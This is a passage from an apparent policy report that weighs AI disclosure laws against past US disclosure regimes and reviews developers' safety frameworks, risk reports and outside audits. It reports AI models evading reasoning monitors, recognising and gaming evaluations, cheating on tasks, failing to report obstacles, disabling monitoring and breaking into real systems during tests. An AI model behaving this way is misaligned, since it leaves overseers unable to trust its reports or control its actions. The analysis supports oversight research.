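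A period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about how large the risk is. Under the usual 95 percent test, ten such years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26 percent. Even an alarming yearly risk of 10 percent would leave a 35 percent chance of a decade without a catastrophe.

Researchers studying a federal AI law would have no good comparison group either. The water study compared suppliers above and below a cutoff, and Tomar used Canadian plants for comparison. A federal law would cover all the leading US developers at once, and most of them are already subject to California's rules. Developers in other countries face different laws, markets and supplies of computing power.

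For these reasons, legislators will never have a study showing that a disclosure law reduced AI catastrophes by some percentage. They have to judge such a law by whether each step between publication and a safer decision seems to work, and by measures of more frequent events.

### More frequent events to measure instead

Researchers in other fields have found such measures. Ho and his co-authors added laboratory-confirmed infections to their hospital data, which raised their count of salmonella cases in Los Angeles from 213 to 1,701 a year. Johnson counted both violations and the inspections that followed serious accidents. Three kinds of measure could serve the same purpose for AI.

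Near misses, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment or a model switching off a monitoring system without anyone being hurt, would be frequent enough to count if the definition were broad. California's definition is much narrower, and the public will see only yearly totals. Tomar's results suggest that this secrecy makes disclosure less effective, because plants improved only once they could see each other's figures.

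Counts of near misses are also hard to interpret because they rise when staff look harder. The water data were similarly affected by gaps in reporting, as federal auditors estimated that states reported to the EPA only 76 percent of health-related violations and 16 percent of failures to monitor or report. An AI company could estimate its own detection rate by hiring outsiders to stage incidents without telling the staff responsible for catching them. If staff catch eight of ten staged incidents and report 40 real ones, the true number is probably about 50, provided staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones.

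A second measure is how well a company protects its model weights. The same team of hired hackers could attack each developer for the same number of weeks, and record how far it got and how long the company took to notice. This would allow comparisons between companies without waiting for a real theft. The details would help thieves, so a law might make only a broad grade public and reserve the rest for officials.

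Test coverage is the share of a developer's models, including internal ones, that it tested for each listed danger before anyone used them. It is the easiest of the three to count, but also the easiest to inflate, because a one-hour test counts as much as a six-week one. A better version would measure whether the tests work. An outside team could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the company's testers find it.

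All three are indirect. About 27 percent of laboratory-confirmed salmonella infections lead to hospitalization, so researchers can predict roughly how many admissions a fall in infections will prevent. Nobody knows what share of AI near misses could have become catastrophes, so a law that cut near misses by a third might cut the risk of catastrophe by much more or much less.

The figures would be most useful if developers started collecting them before the law's other duties took effect. Tomar could measure the effect of publishing emissions because plants had already reported them privately for two years. Without a similar baseline, researchers would struggle to tell whether an AI disclosure law had changed even the everyday practices it was meant to improve.

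## Past federal bargains that began with disclosure

A disclosure law that barely changes what companies do could still be worth passing if it led to stronger rules later. Many supporters of California's SB 53 make this argument. Future of Privacy Forum reported that they saw the bill as "a critical first step". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building up evidence, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that the disclosures will give officials the data they need to address risks as they emerge. The argument assumes that published information will show officials and voters where the danger lies, and that they will then demand stronger rules.

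The rival substitution claim is that a weak law takes the place of a strong one. Legislators feel they have acted, the industry can say the government has dealt with the problem, and preemption stops the states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a California report on AI policy that found transparency alone "insufficient." The California report cited tobacco because the companies distorted what the public understood, but tobacco is also the best example of substitution.

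### Cigarette labels from 1965 to 2009

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard to call for action. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement to warn that smoking is dangerous and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York and other states also moved to regulate. The FTC delayed enforcement for six months at Congress's request, and Congress passed its own law before the rule took effect. Justice Stevens (1992) wrote in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* that this law adopted half of the FTC's rule, requiring warnings on packs but prohibiting anyone from requiring them in advertisements.

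Congress's *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required cigarette packs to carry a label that said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The act indefinitely barred federal, state and local authorities from requiring any other health statement on packs, and barred them until 1 July 1969 from requiring any in advertisements. It also required the Federal Trade Commission and the health department to report to Congress every year and recommend legislation. The tobacco industry had lobbied for the softer wording and the limits on state and local governments, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General who had set up the 1964 committee, later called the act a "hoax on the American people", according to a CDC history of tobacco control.

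The label seems to have done little. In 1967 the FTC told Congress that surveys showed no effect on smoking and recommended a warning that named specific diseases, according to *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*. But the yearly reports were useful to other officials. In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television. *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969) drew on the health department's reports of 1967 and 1968 and on an FTC report about how advertisements calmed smokers' fears. The FCC timed its proposal to let Congress know what the agency would do if Congress did nothing before the advertising provisions expired. In May the FTC revived its own plan for warnings in advertisements, and state authorities were also preparing measures.

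Congress responded with a second bargain, which became law in April 1970. It banned cigarette commercials from radio and television and changed the label to state that smoking "is dangerous". It also prohibited states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. The 1965 act had only stopped states from requiring particular statements in advertisements, and only for a few years, whereas the new clause had no end date. Congress backdated the clause to 1 July 1969, the day the old one expired, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The FTC had to wait until July 1971 to act, and in 1972 it extended the warnings to print advertisements.

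Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, argue that even the broadcast ban was a mistake for public health. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give significant time to the case against smoking. That obligation ended when the commercials did, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere. Glantz et al. believe the anti-smoking messages had influenced people more than the commercials had.

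Preemption also protected the companies in court. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three manufacturers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 for promises that one company had broken before 1966, but the lower courts had thrown out most claims about what the companies told the public after that. In 1992 the Supreme Court restored some of those claims. It held that the 1965 act did not affect lawsuits for damages. Four justices read the second act as blocking claims that advertisements should have carried clearer warnings, and their opinion became the working test. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains that claims of fraud, broken promises and conspiracy survived. In 2001 the Court relied on the same clause to strike down Massachusetts rules against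 cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds.

No federal agency regulated the safety of cigarettes themselves until June 2009, 44 years after the first labelling law. The new statute gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to set standards for tobacco products. It also restored states' power to limit when, where and how companies advertise, though not what the advertisements say. It removed states' power to set their own product standards, except on fire safety.

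That exception provides the best evidence in the tobacco case because it allows a comparison within one industry. No federal law had preempted state rules on the fire risk of cigarettes, and Glantz and colleagues point out that states developed such rules while the industry was blocking federal action. States also remained free to restrict sales to minors and smoking in public places. They could not act on warnings, and Glantz and colleagues considered the American labels of 2009 the weakest in the world. Glantz and colleagues criticized the 2009 compromise and probably make the earlier ones look worse than they were. For instance, they describe the 1965 act as preempting all controls on cigarette advertising, although the Supreme Court had read it much more narrowly and the broad clause came only in 1970.

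Smokeless tobacco went through the first stage of this history much faster. Massachusetts passed a law requiring a warning on snuff in 1985, and 26 states had passed warning laws by January 1986. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes* describes how these laws put pressure on the federal government to act and on the industry to negotiate a federal warning that would preempt them. The law Congress passed in 1986 preempted the states' warnings but expressly preserved lawsuits for damages, so Congress can preempt state rules without protecting an industry in court if it words the law carefully.

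### The food label that displaced Vermont's

Vermont's law on labelling genetically engineered food, passed in 2014, took effect on 1 July 2016. Four weeks later, the U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) preempted it, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *First-Ever Federal Labeling Requirements for Bioengineered Foods Signed Into Law*. The federal law set no end date for the preemption and gave the Agriculture Department two years to write the federal rules. The department issued them in 2018, but they did not become fully mandatory until 1 January 2022, so for almost five and a half years food companies had to follow neither Vermont's rule nor a federal one.

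The federal label was also easy to miss, because a manufacturer could use a scannable code with only the words "Scan here for more food information". The department's rules exempted highly refined foods, such as oils and sugars, if tests could no longer detect the modified genetic material. Retailers and campaign groups sued in 2020. According to Patel and Luo in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, a federal appeals court held in October 2025 that the department had misread the law in creating that exemption, and that the lower court should have struck down the rules on codes and text messages. Hightower (2026) reported in *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food standard* that the lower court was still collecting submissions in April 2026 on what to do about the codes.

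No safety rules followed the label, but this is only weak evidence for substitution. The statute prohibits officials from treating an approved food as less safe because it is bioengineered, so Congress never meant the label to reveal a danger. The case is more useful as a warning about delay. If Congress preempted state AI laws in early 2027 and federal duties were as slow to take effect as the food label, developers would have no binding disclosure rules until mid-2032. Keeping state laws in force until the federal duties take effect, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has asked, would prevent this gap.

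### Chemical releases, trans fats and company accounts

The Toxics Release Inventory is the strongest example in support of the stepping-stone claim. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A later release from a plant in West Virginia drew attention to the danger in the United States, and in 1986 Congress passed the law that created the inventory, as Reitze recounts in *Control of Hazardous Air Pollution*. The first federal list of chemicals came from existing reporting lists in New Jersey and Maryland, according to the EPA's *Toxic Release Inventory (TRI), 1990*. The federal law left state rules in place.

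The first figures, released in 1989, changed what people believed about toxic air pollution. Many observers had thought it mainly affected workers and others close to the source, and the EPA had regulated only seven toxic air pollutants since 1970. The reports showed that industry was releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds a year. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites this figure to explain why the problem was widespread. In November 1990 Congress took most of the choice away from the EPA by naming 189 chemicals in the statute and setting deadlines for emission standards in each industry. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Congress also required plans for accidental releases and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

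Congress's audit office, the GAO (1991), testified that federal and state governments had used the inventory to enact laws controlling toxic emissions, and that the data had prompted some companies to set targets for reducing them. These changes came within four years of the disclosure law and less than two years after the first figures were published. Congress might have dealt with toxic emissions in 1990 anyway, because they were part of a large package that also covered acid rain. Still, officials at the time credited the data, and there is no similar evidence for the cigarette label.

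The inventory was powerful partly because it was simple. The figure of 2.7 billion pounds was easy to understand, and a senator could ask how much of it came from plants in their own state. California's yearly summary of AI incidents will cover a few events of different kinds, and readers will have little idea whether three incidents is a lot.

Stronger rules on trans fats followed disclosure without a disaster to prompt them. After research linked trans fats to heart disease, the FDA required food companies to list them on nutrition labels from January 2006. Many companies changed their recipes. New York City voted in December 2006 to restrict trans fats in restaurants, and California passed a statewide restaurant law in 2008. In 2015 the FDA ruled that partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source, were no longer generally recognised as safe, and gave companies three years to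 stop using them. Federal law prevented states from requiring a different nutrition label, but they could still ban the ingredient.

The trans fat label probably made the later ban easier to adopt by lowering its cost to manufacturers. By 2015 many of them had found substitutes, so they had less reason to fight it. AI disclosure could work the same way. If published frameworks made it normal for developers to let outsiders test their models, a later law requiring outside tests would cost most developers little, and those already paying for tests might support it.

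Securities law took far longer to add federal inspection of auditors. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to publish audited accounts when they sold shares to the public, and investors, analysts and journalists have used company accounts ever since. But the accounting profession largely supervised itself for almost seven decades, while companies chose and paid their own auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after hiding debts with its auditor's approval. The telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in July 2002, and within days Congress created a federal board to inspect and discipline audit firms. States had regulated share sales since 1911 and kept that power until 1996, when Congress preempted much of it but left them able to prosecute fraud.

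Some investors found warning signs in Enron's filings and bet against its shares months before the collapse. So disclosure reached people who could interpret it, but they used it to make money, and Congress acted only after shareholders and employees had lost billions.

| Case | Years from disclosure to stronger rules | Who used the disclosures | Was there a disaster? | What states could do meanwhile |
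|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 5 to the broadcast ban; 44 to product regulation | Few smokers changed their habits; companies used the label as a defence in court | No single event, but constant deaths | Set rules on sales, smoking in public and fire safety, but not on warnings |
| Bioengineered food | None after 10 | Shoppers, if they noticed | No | Nothing on labelling |
| Toxic releases | 4 | Congress, states, the EPA and companies | Yes, before the disclosure law | Set stricter rules |
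| Trans fats | 9 to the ruling; 12 to removal | Shoppers and manufacturers | No | Ban the ingredient, but not change the label |
| Company accounts | 69 to federal oversight of auditors | Investors, analysts and journalists | Yes, just before the stronger rules | Regulate share sales until 1996; prosecute fraud throughout |

### How much five cases can prove

The table is only weak evidence that preemption blocks progress. The two laws that came with a preemption bargain did worst, but if preemption made no difference and two of the five cases were bound to fail, both failures would still fall on the two preempted cases one time in ten. The evidence is weaker still because these are well-known cases that people remember for how they turned out. A random sample would include disclosure laws that led to nothing and that few people have heard of.

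The table also counts the cigarette law as a failure, although a ban on broadcast advertising followed within five years. Leaving states free to act doesn't guarantee federal progress. States may regulate the greenhouse gas emissions that large plants must report, but Congress has never set a general limit on them.

Preemption may also be a symptom of an industry's political strength, since an industry that can get a preemption clause could probably defeat later bills without one. Cigarette companies would have resisted regulation under any statute, and they knew about the health evidence long before they admitted it. But the same companies lost in the states on fire safety, where they had no preemption clause to protect them as they did on warnings, which partly answers this objection. The answer is only partial because requiring cigarettes that start fewer fires also threatened sales less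 than graphic warnings would have.

### Conditions that favoured stronger rules

The details of each case are more informative than the count because they let readers check whether the features that could distinguish the two outcomes did what their supporters expect.

Rulemaking power matters most when an agency has to use it. The FDA could remove trans fats without a new act of Congress because it already had authority over unsafe additives. But the EPA had power over toxic air pollutants for two decades and regulated only seven of them until Congress gave it a list and deadlines. Federal securities regulators likewise had broad powers over company accounts from the 1930s but left most supervision of auditors to the profession. It therefore matters that the June draft only allowed the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, while the July text ordered it to.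 A disclosure-only law that neither allowed nor required such rules would need a new act of Congress for every improvement.

An expiry date on preemption can reopen the bargain, but either side may gain from the new terms. The 1969 deadline worked as intended at first. It gave the FCC and FTC a reason to prepare proposals, and Congress had two rounds of official reports to read. If Congress had done nothing, the industry would have faced new federal and state rules, so it was under pressure to accept the broadcast ban. But in the negotiation it also gained broader and permanent protection from the states.

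Another weakness of the June draft's three-year limit was that the disclosure duties would have expired together with the preemption. By contrast, the warning label stayed when the advertising provisions of 1965 expired. Under the June draft, supporters of federal disclosure would have had to bargain for it again, and developers could have asked for longer preemption in return. Letting only the preemption expire would put the pressure on the industry. The June draft would also have left Congress with less evidence, because the frameworks would have been binding for only about two years.

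States' freedom to act first has the most consistent record. State reporting lists supplied the contents of the chemical inventory. City and state restrictions on trans fats came years before the FDA's ruling. Twenty-six state laws led to the federal warning on smokeless tobacco, and Vermont's law led to the federal food label. In the last two cases, this success also led to the states losing their authority, because companies facing several different state laws wanted one federal rule. State laws similarly prompted the AI bills of 2026.

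If the resulting federal law is a ceiling, this pressure works only once, because companies that no longer fear stricter state rules have little reason to return to Congress and accept stronger federal ones. The stepping-stone claim is therefore most plausible for a federal floor and least plausible for the bargain its supporters in Congress originally proposed.

Even under good conditions, the fastest of the five cases took four years, and it began after thousands of people had died. That may be too slow for AI, given how quickly models are improving. Nor can anyone rely on a scandal to force Congress to act, as Enron did, because these laws are meant to prevent the first catastrophe, and rules written after a failure can only help prevent the next one.

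A bad bargain is also hard to reopen when politics changes. The 1970 tobacco preemption clause lasted 39 years. The 2009 tobacco law grew out of a failed 1997 settlement, and Glantz and colleagues complain that its supporters kept terms they had negotiated when they expected Republicans to dominate government for years, even after the 2008 election strengthened their position. Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could avoid that mistake by starting from the December bills. If they accepted permanent preemption to get a president's signature, a later Congress would have to repeal it over the objections of the companies it protected.

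## What reviews of developers' published documents found

Lawmakers can build on disclosures only if the documents contain useful information. Two indexes grade what AI developers publish and how they handle risk. The evaluation group METR has also compared one company's public account of its risks with confidential material.

### Grades for openness and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about their general-purpose models. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. AIgazine reported that IBM scored 95 and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

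Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the result as a loss of openness, but part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. If those four had averaged 20 and the other nine had averaged 58, the overall average would have dropped to 46 without any company becoming less open. Companies' cooperation also affects the results. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

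The index covers models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which all came out before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It therefore gives a baseline but can't show what the law changed. It measures openness, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model thoroughly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy, monitoring and research for keeping much more capable systems under control.

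| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
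| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- | F |

Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety, and the gap was widest at Anthropic, which publishes the most. So the experts thought the plans themselves were weak, not that good plans were poorly documented. They thought this even of companies that described their plans fairly well.

These grades are judgements by experts who chose how to weigh the evidence. Both the institute and Encode, whose founder sat on the panel, signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding standards. A reader who thinks present risks are small would probably give higher grades for the same evidence.

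### Frameworks after SB 53 took effect

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models. Meta's framework gives more detail on how the company identifies risks.

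The frameworks became more complete but not much more binding. According to the institute, they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives, and xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. This is roughly what one would expect from the text of SB 53.

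California's law may have contributed to the extra coverage. The five companies with fuller frameworks are all American, while the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published none. Mistral, which is French, has not published a full framework either, so European rules had not been enough to produce one there. But the American companies' models also became much more dangerous during the year in which they updated their frameworks, so they might have written more even without the law. Among the American companies, one overall grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the Chinese companies, two fell and one stayed the same. These grades are weak evidence about the law's effect because they cover so few companies and because new indicators on incidents and military use affected the latest grades.

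Anthropic's second framework is a more direct sign of legal influence, but a less encouraging one. The company has published successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it now also has a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a weaker second framework of this kind, and objected that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

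Judging by its name, the compliance framework appears to be the document Anthropic publishes to satisfy SB 53. If so, the state can penalise the company for breaking the weaker set of promises. The stronger set would remain largely voluntary, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply to it. Splitting the document in two therefore lets the company keep its more ambitious language without the same legal risk.

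### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that go beyond SB 53, partly because they cover unreleased models. The second, published in August 2026, covers February to July and is 186 pages long. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap, so its earlier assessment was sincere but based on a mistake.

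Some of the report's other admissions were embarrassing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a case in which AI agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also admitted that it had repeatedly let its training process grade the models' written reasoning. Grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Because the report is already so candid, it is a demanding test of whether outsiders would reach different conclusions if they saw more.

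In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes three main arguments. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. The second is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad aims that nobody has detected. The third is that monitoring and other safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such aims.

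In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and did not inspect the company's systems. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of these changes altered a conclusion.

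METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Of these reasons, limited capabilities are the most likely to stop applying.

Two readers can agree that a current model is safe and still disagree widely about the next one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each sees a 5 percent chance that a model is capable of secretly causing a catastrophe. The more trusting reader puts the chance that the model has dangerous aims at 5 percent and the chance that the safeguards would fail at 50 percent. The other puts them at 20 and 80 percent. Multiplying the three chances gives a risk of about 0.1 percent for the first reader and 0.8 percent for the second, and both might call that low. If next year's model is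 certain to have this capability, the risks rise to 2.5 and 16 percent.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is reassuring only to the extent that the methods would have detected a high one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's risk is high. If the company's methods would find low risk in 95 percent of cases where the risk is low and 10 percent of cases where it is high, a finding of low risk reduces the official's estimate to under 3 percent. If the methods would miss a high risk 70 percent of the time, the same finding reduces the estimate only to about 16 percent. Model reports usually give the finding and describe the tests, but they seldom give the rate at which those tests would miss a high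 risk.

After seeing the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall rating of the risk stayed low because it depended mostly on capabilities, but someone who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave the examples out, since an account of how a monitor failed could help someone evade it, and SB 53 allows redactions for security. Even so, a document with no false statements can give too favourable an impression if the most awkward evidence is left out because it is also the most sensitive.

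California's officials don't receive unredacted copies, so they would be in much the same position as the public here. METR's experience supports the July FRONTIER Act's requirement to supply unredacted copies, though officials would still need enough expertise to understand what an example implied.

### What closer access added

From October, Anthropic gave METR much more access. Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and that they had company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

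METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on this kind of access, including extensive non-public data. The section covers the risk that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic thus agreed about the present danger but differed about the threshold, despite having much the same evidence. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so readers comparing the two reports have to account for changes in both the threshold and the models.

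In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and list important evidence that it could not discuss. METR's greater access therefore gave the public a better-informed opinion, but readers had to trust METR because they could check little of its reasoning. Publishing all of the redacted evidence would not have settled the matter, because METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of it.

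METR's reviews improved what Anthropic disclosed. In March, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and an assessment of a revised version that Anthropic had since supplied. METR expected the company to update the public text accordingly. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and again expected a corrected public version.

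The prospect of outside review helped correct an incomplete disclosure by Anthropic before the reviewer, METR, had read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and in July it voluntarily disclosed three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

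Anthropic is unusual because it had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and voluntarily gave METR access. Companies that publish less may have more to hide or may have investigated less, and nobody with comparable access has checked. A disclosure-only law would not require them to allow such access.

### Tests that models recognise

Even a scrupulous company with an honest auditor has a problem if its model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

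OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported mostly reassuring results. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. They may have taken fewer improper actions because they behave better, or partly because they more often recognised that the tasks were simulated.

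Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks and 5 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, the measured rate is 4 percent. If its successor behaves just as badly in real tasks but recognises 80 percent of the tests, the measured rate is 1 percent. The developer would truthfully report that measured misbehaviour had fallen by three-quarters, although users would see no change.

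A clean test result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. If 1,000 test runs turn up no misbehaviour, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3 percent. If the model recognised 900 of those tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 runs are informative, and the bound rises to about 3 percent.

Readers could correct for this if they knew how many tests the model recognised. Developers can count the runs in which a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, and a law could require them to publish that count. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, particularly if it is good at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and the count is then too low by an unknown amount. More realistic tests would help, though developers would have to keep improving them as models got better at telling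 tests from real use.

METR's main disagreement with the sabotage report in March was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also worries that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer elsewhere. More generally, Cotra argues that the science of measuring these risks is too young for companies to make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Penalties for false statements work poorly under those conditions, because a company may not know that its statement is false.

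### An outside measure of cheating

Shared tests would at least let readers compare companies, which is hard to do from system cards. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Gray Swan ran the models through 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
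| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking partly matches the Future of Life Institute's grades, since the best models from the three top-graded companies cheated far less than xAI's. Astra's low rate also fits OpenAI's own report of fewer improper actions. But the two Google models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold. Readers could not see this difference in a single company-wide grade or in the company's framework, since both can cover models that behave very differently.

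Evaluation awareness can distort outside tests too. If Astra recognised four out of five scenarios as tests and never cheated in those, a true cheating rate of 4 percent would be measured as 0.8 percent, and the model would be no more honest than Fable 5.2. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Gray Swan's figures are still more useful than self-reports for comparing models. The gap between 4 and 51 percent is also too large to be explained by a modest difference in awareness.

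Cheating on a task is at most distantly related to catastrophic risk, but it happens often enough to measure, so it could be one of the near-miss measures that a disclosure law standardises. Gray Swan built its tracker without any law requiring developers to publish results. A federal law could extend this kind of measurement to unreleased models, which outside startups normally cannot access.

### A published promise and its withdrawal

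Anthropic's policy on pausing tests whether readers can hold a developer to what it has published. Until February 2026, the company was committed to unilaterally slowing or stopping development if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. SB 53 was already in force but did not forbid the change.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience. Because the policies were published, the change was visible, and readers who doubt the institute's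 grades can check this finding by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

Critics objected, but Anthropic did not restore the promise. Calvin included the change in a list of complaints in October, and Amodei replied that the company had needed the flexibility. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The critics had found and understood the change, but none of them could make the company reverse it.

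Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic encourages a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safer practices are possible and others copy them. He cites choices that burden the company, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for SB 53, which Anthropic had wanted to be stronger. The argument is somewhat persuasive for practices that a company can adopt without falling far behind competitors, and Anthropic's access terms for METR could become a model for others. It is weak for a promise to pause, because a company that keeps the promise falls behind. All four companies named by the institute have moved away from that promise.

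Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing one kind of training in the autumn to improve safety. They slowed it after their models misbehaved in a series of incidents, and no published pledge required them to.

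## What the incidents of 2026 showed

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation was an early test of whether California could hold a developer to a promise in the developer's safety framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

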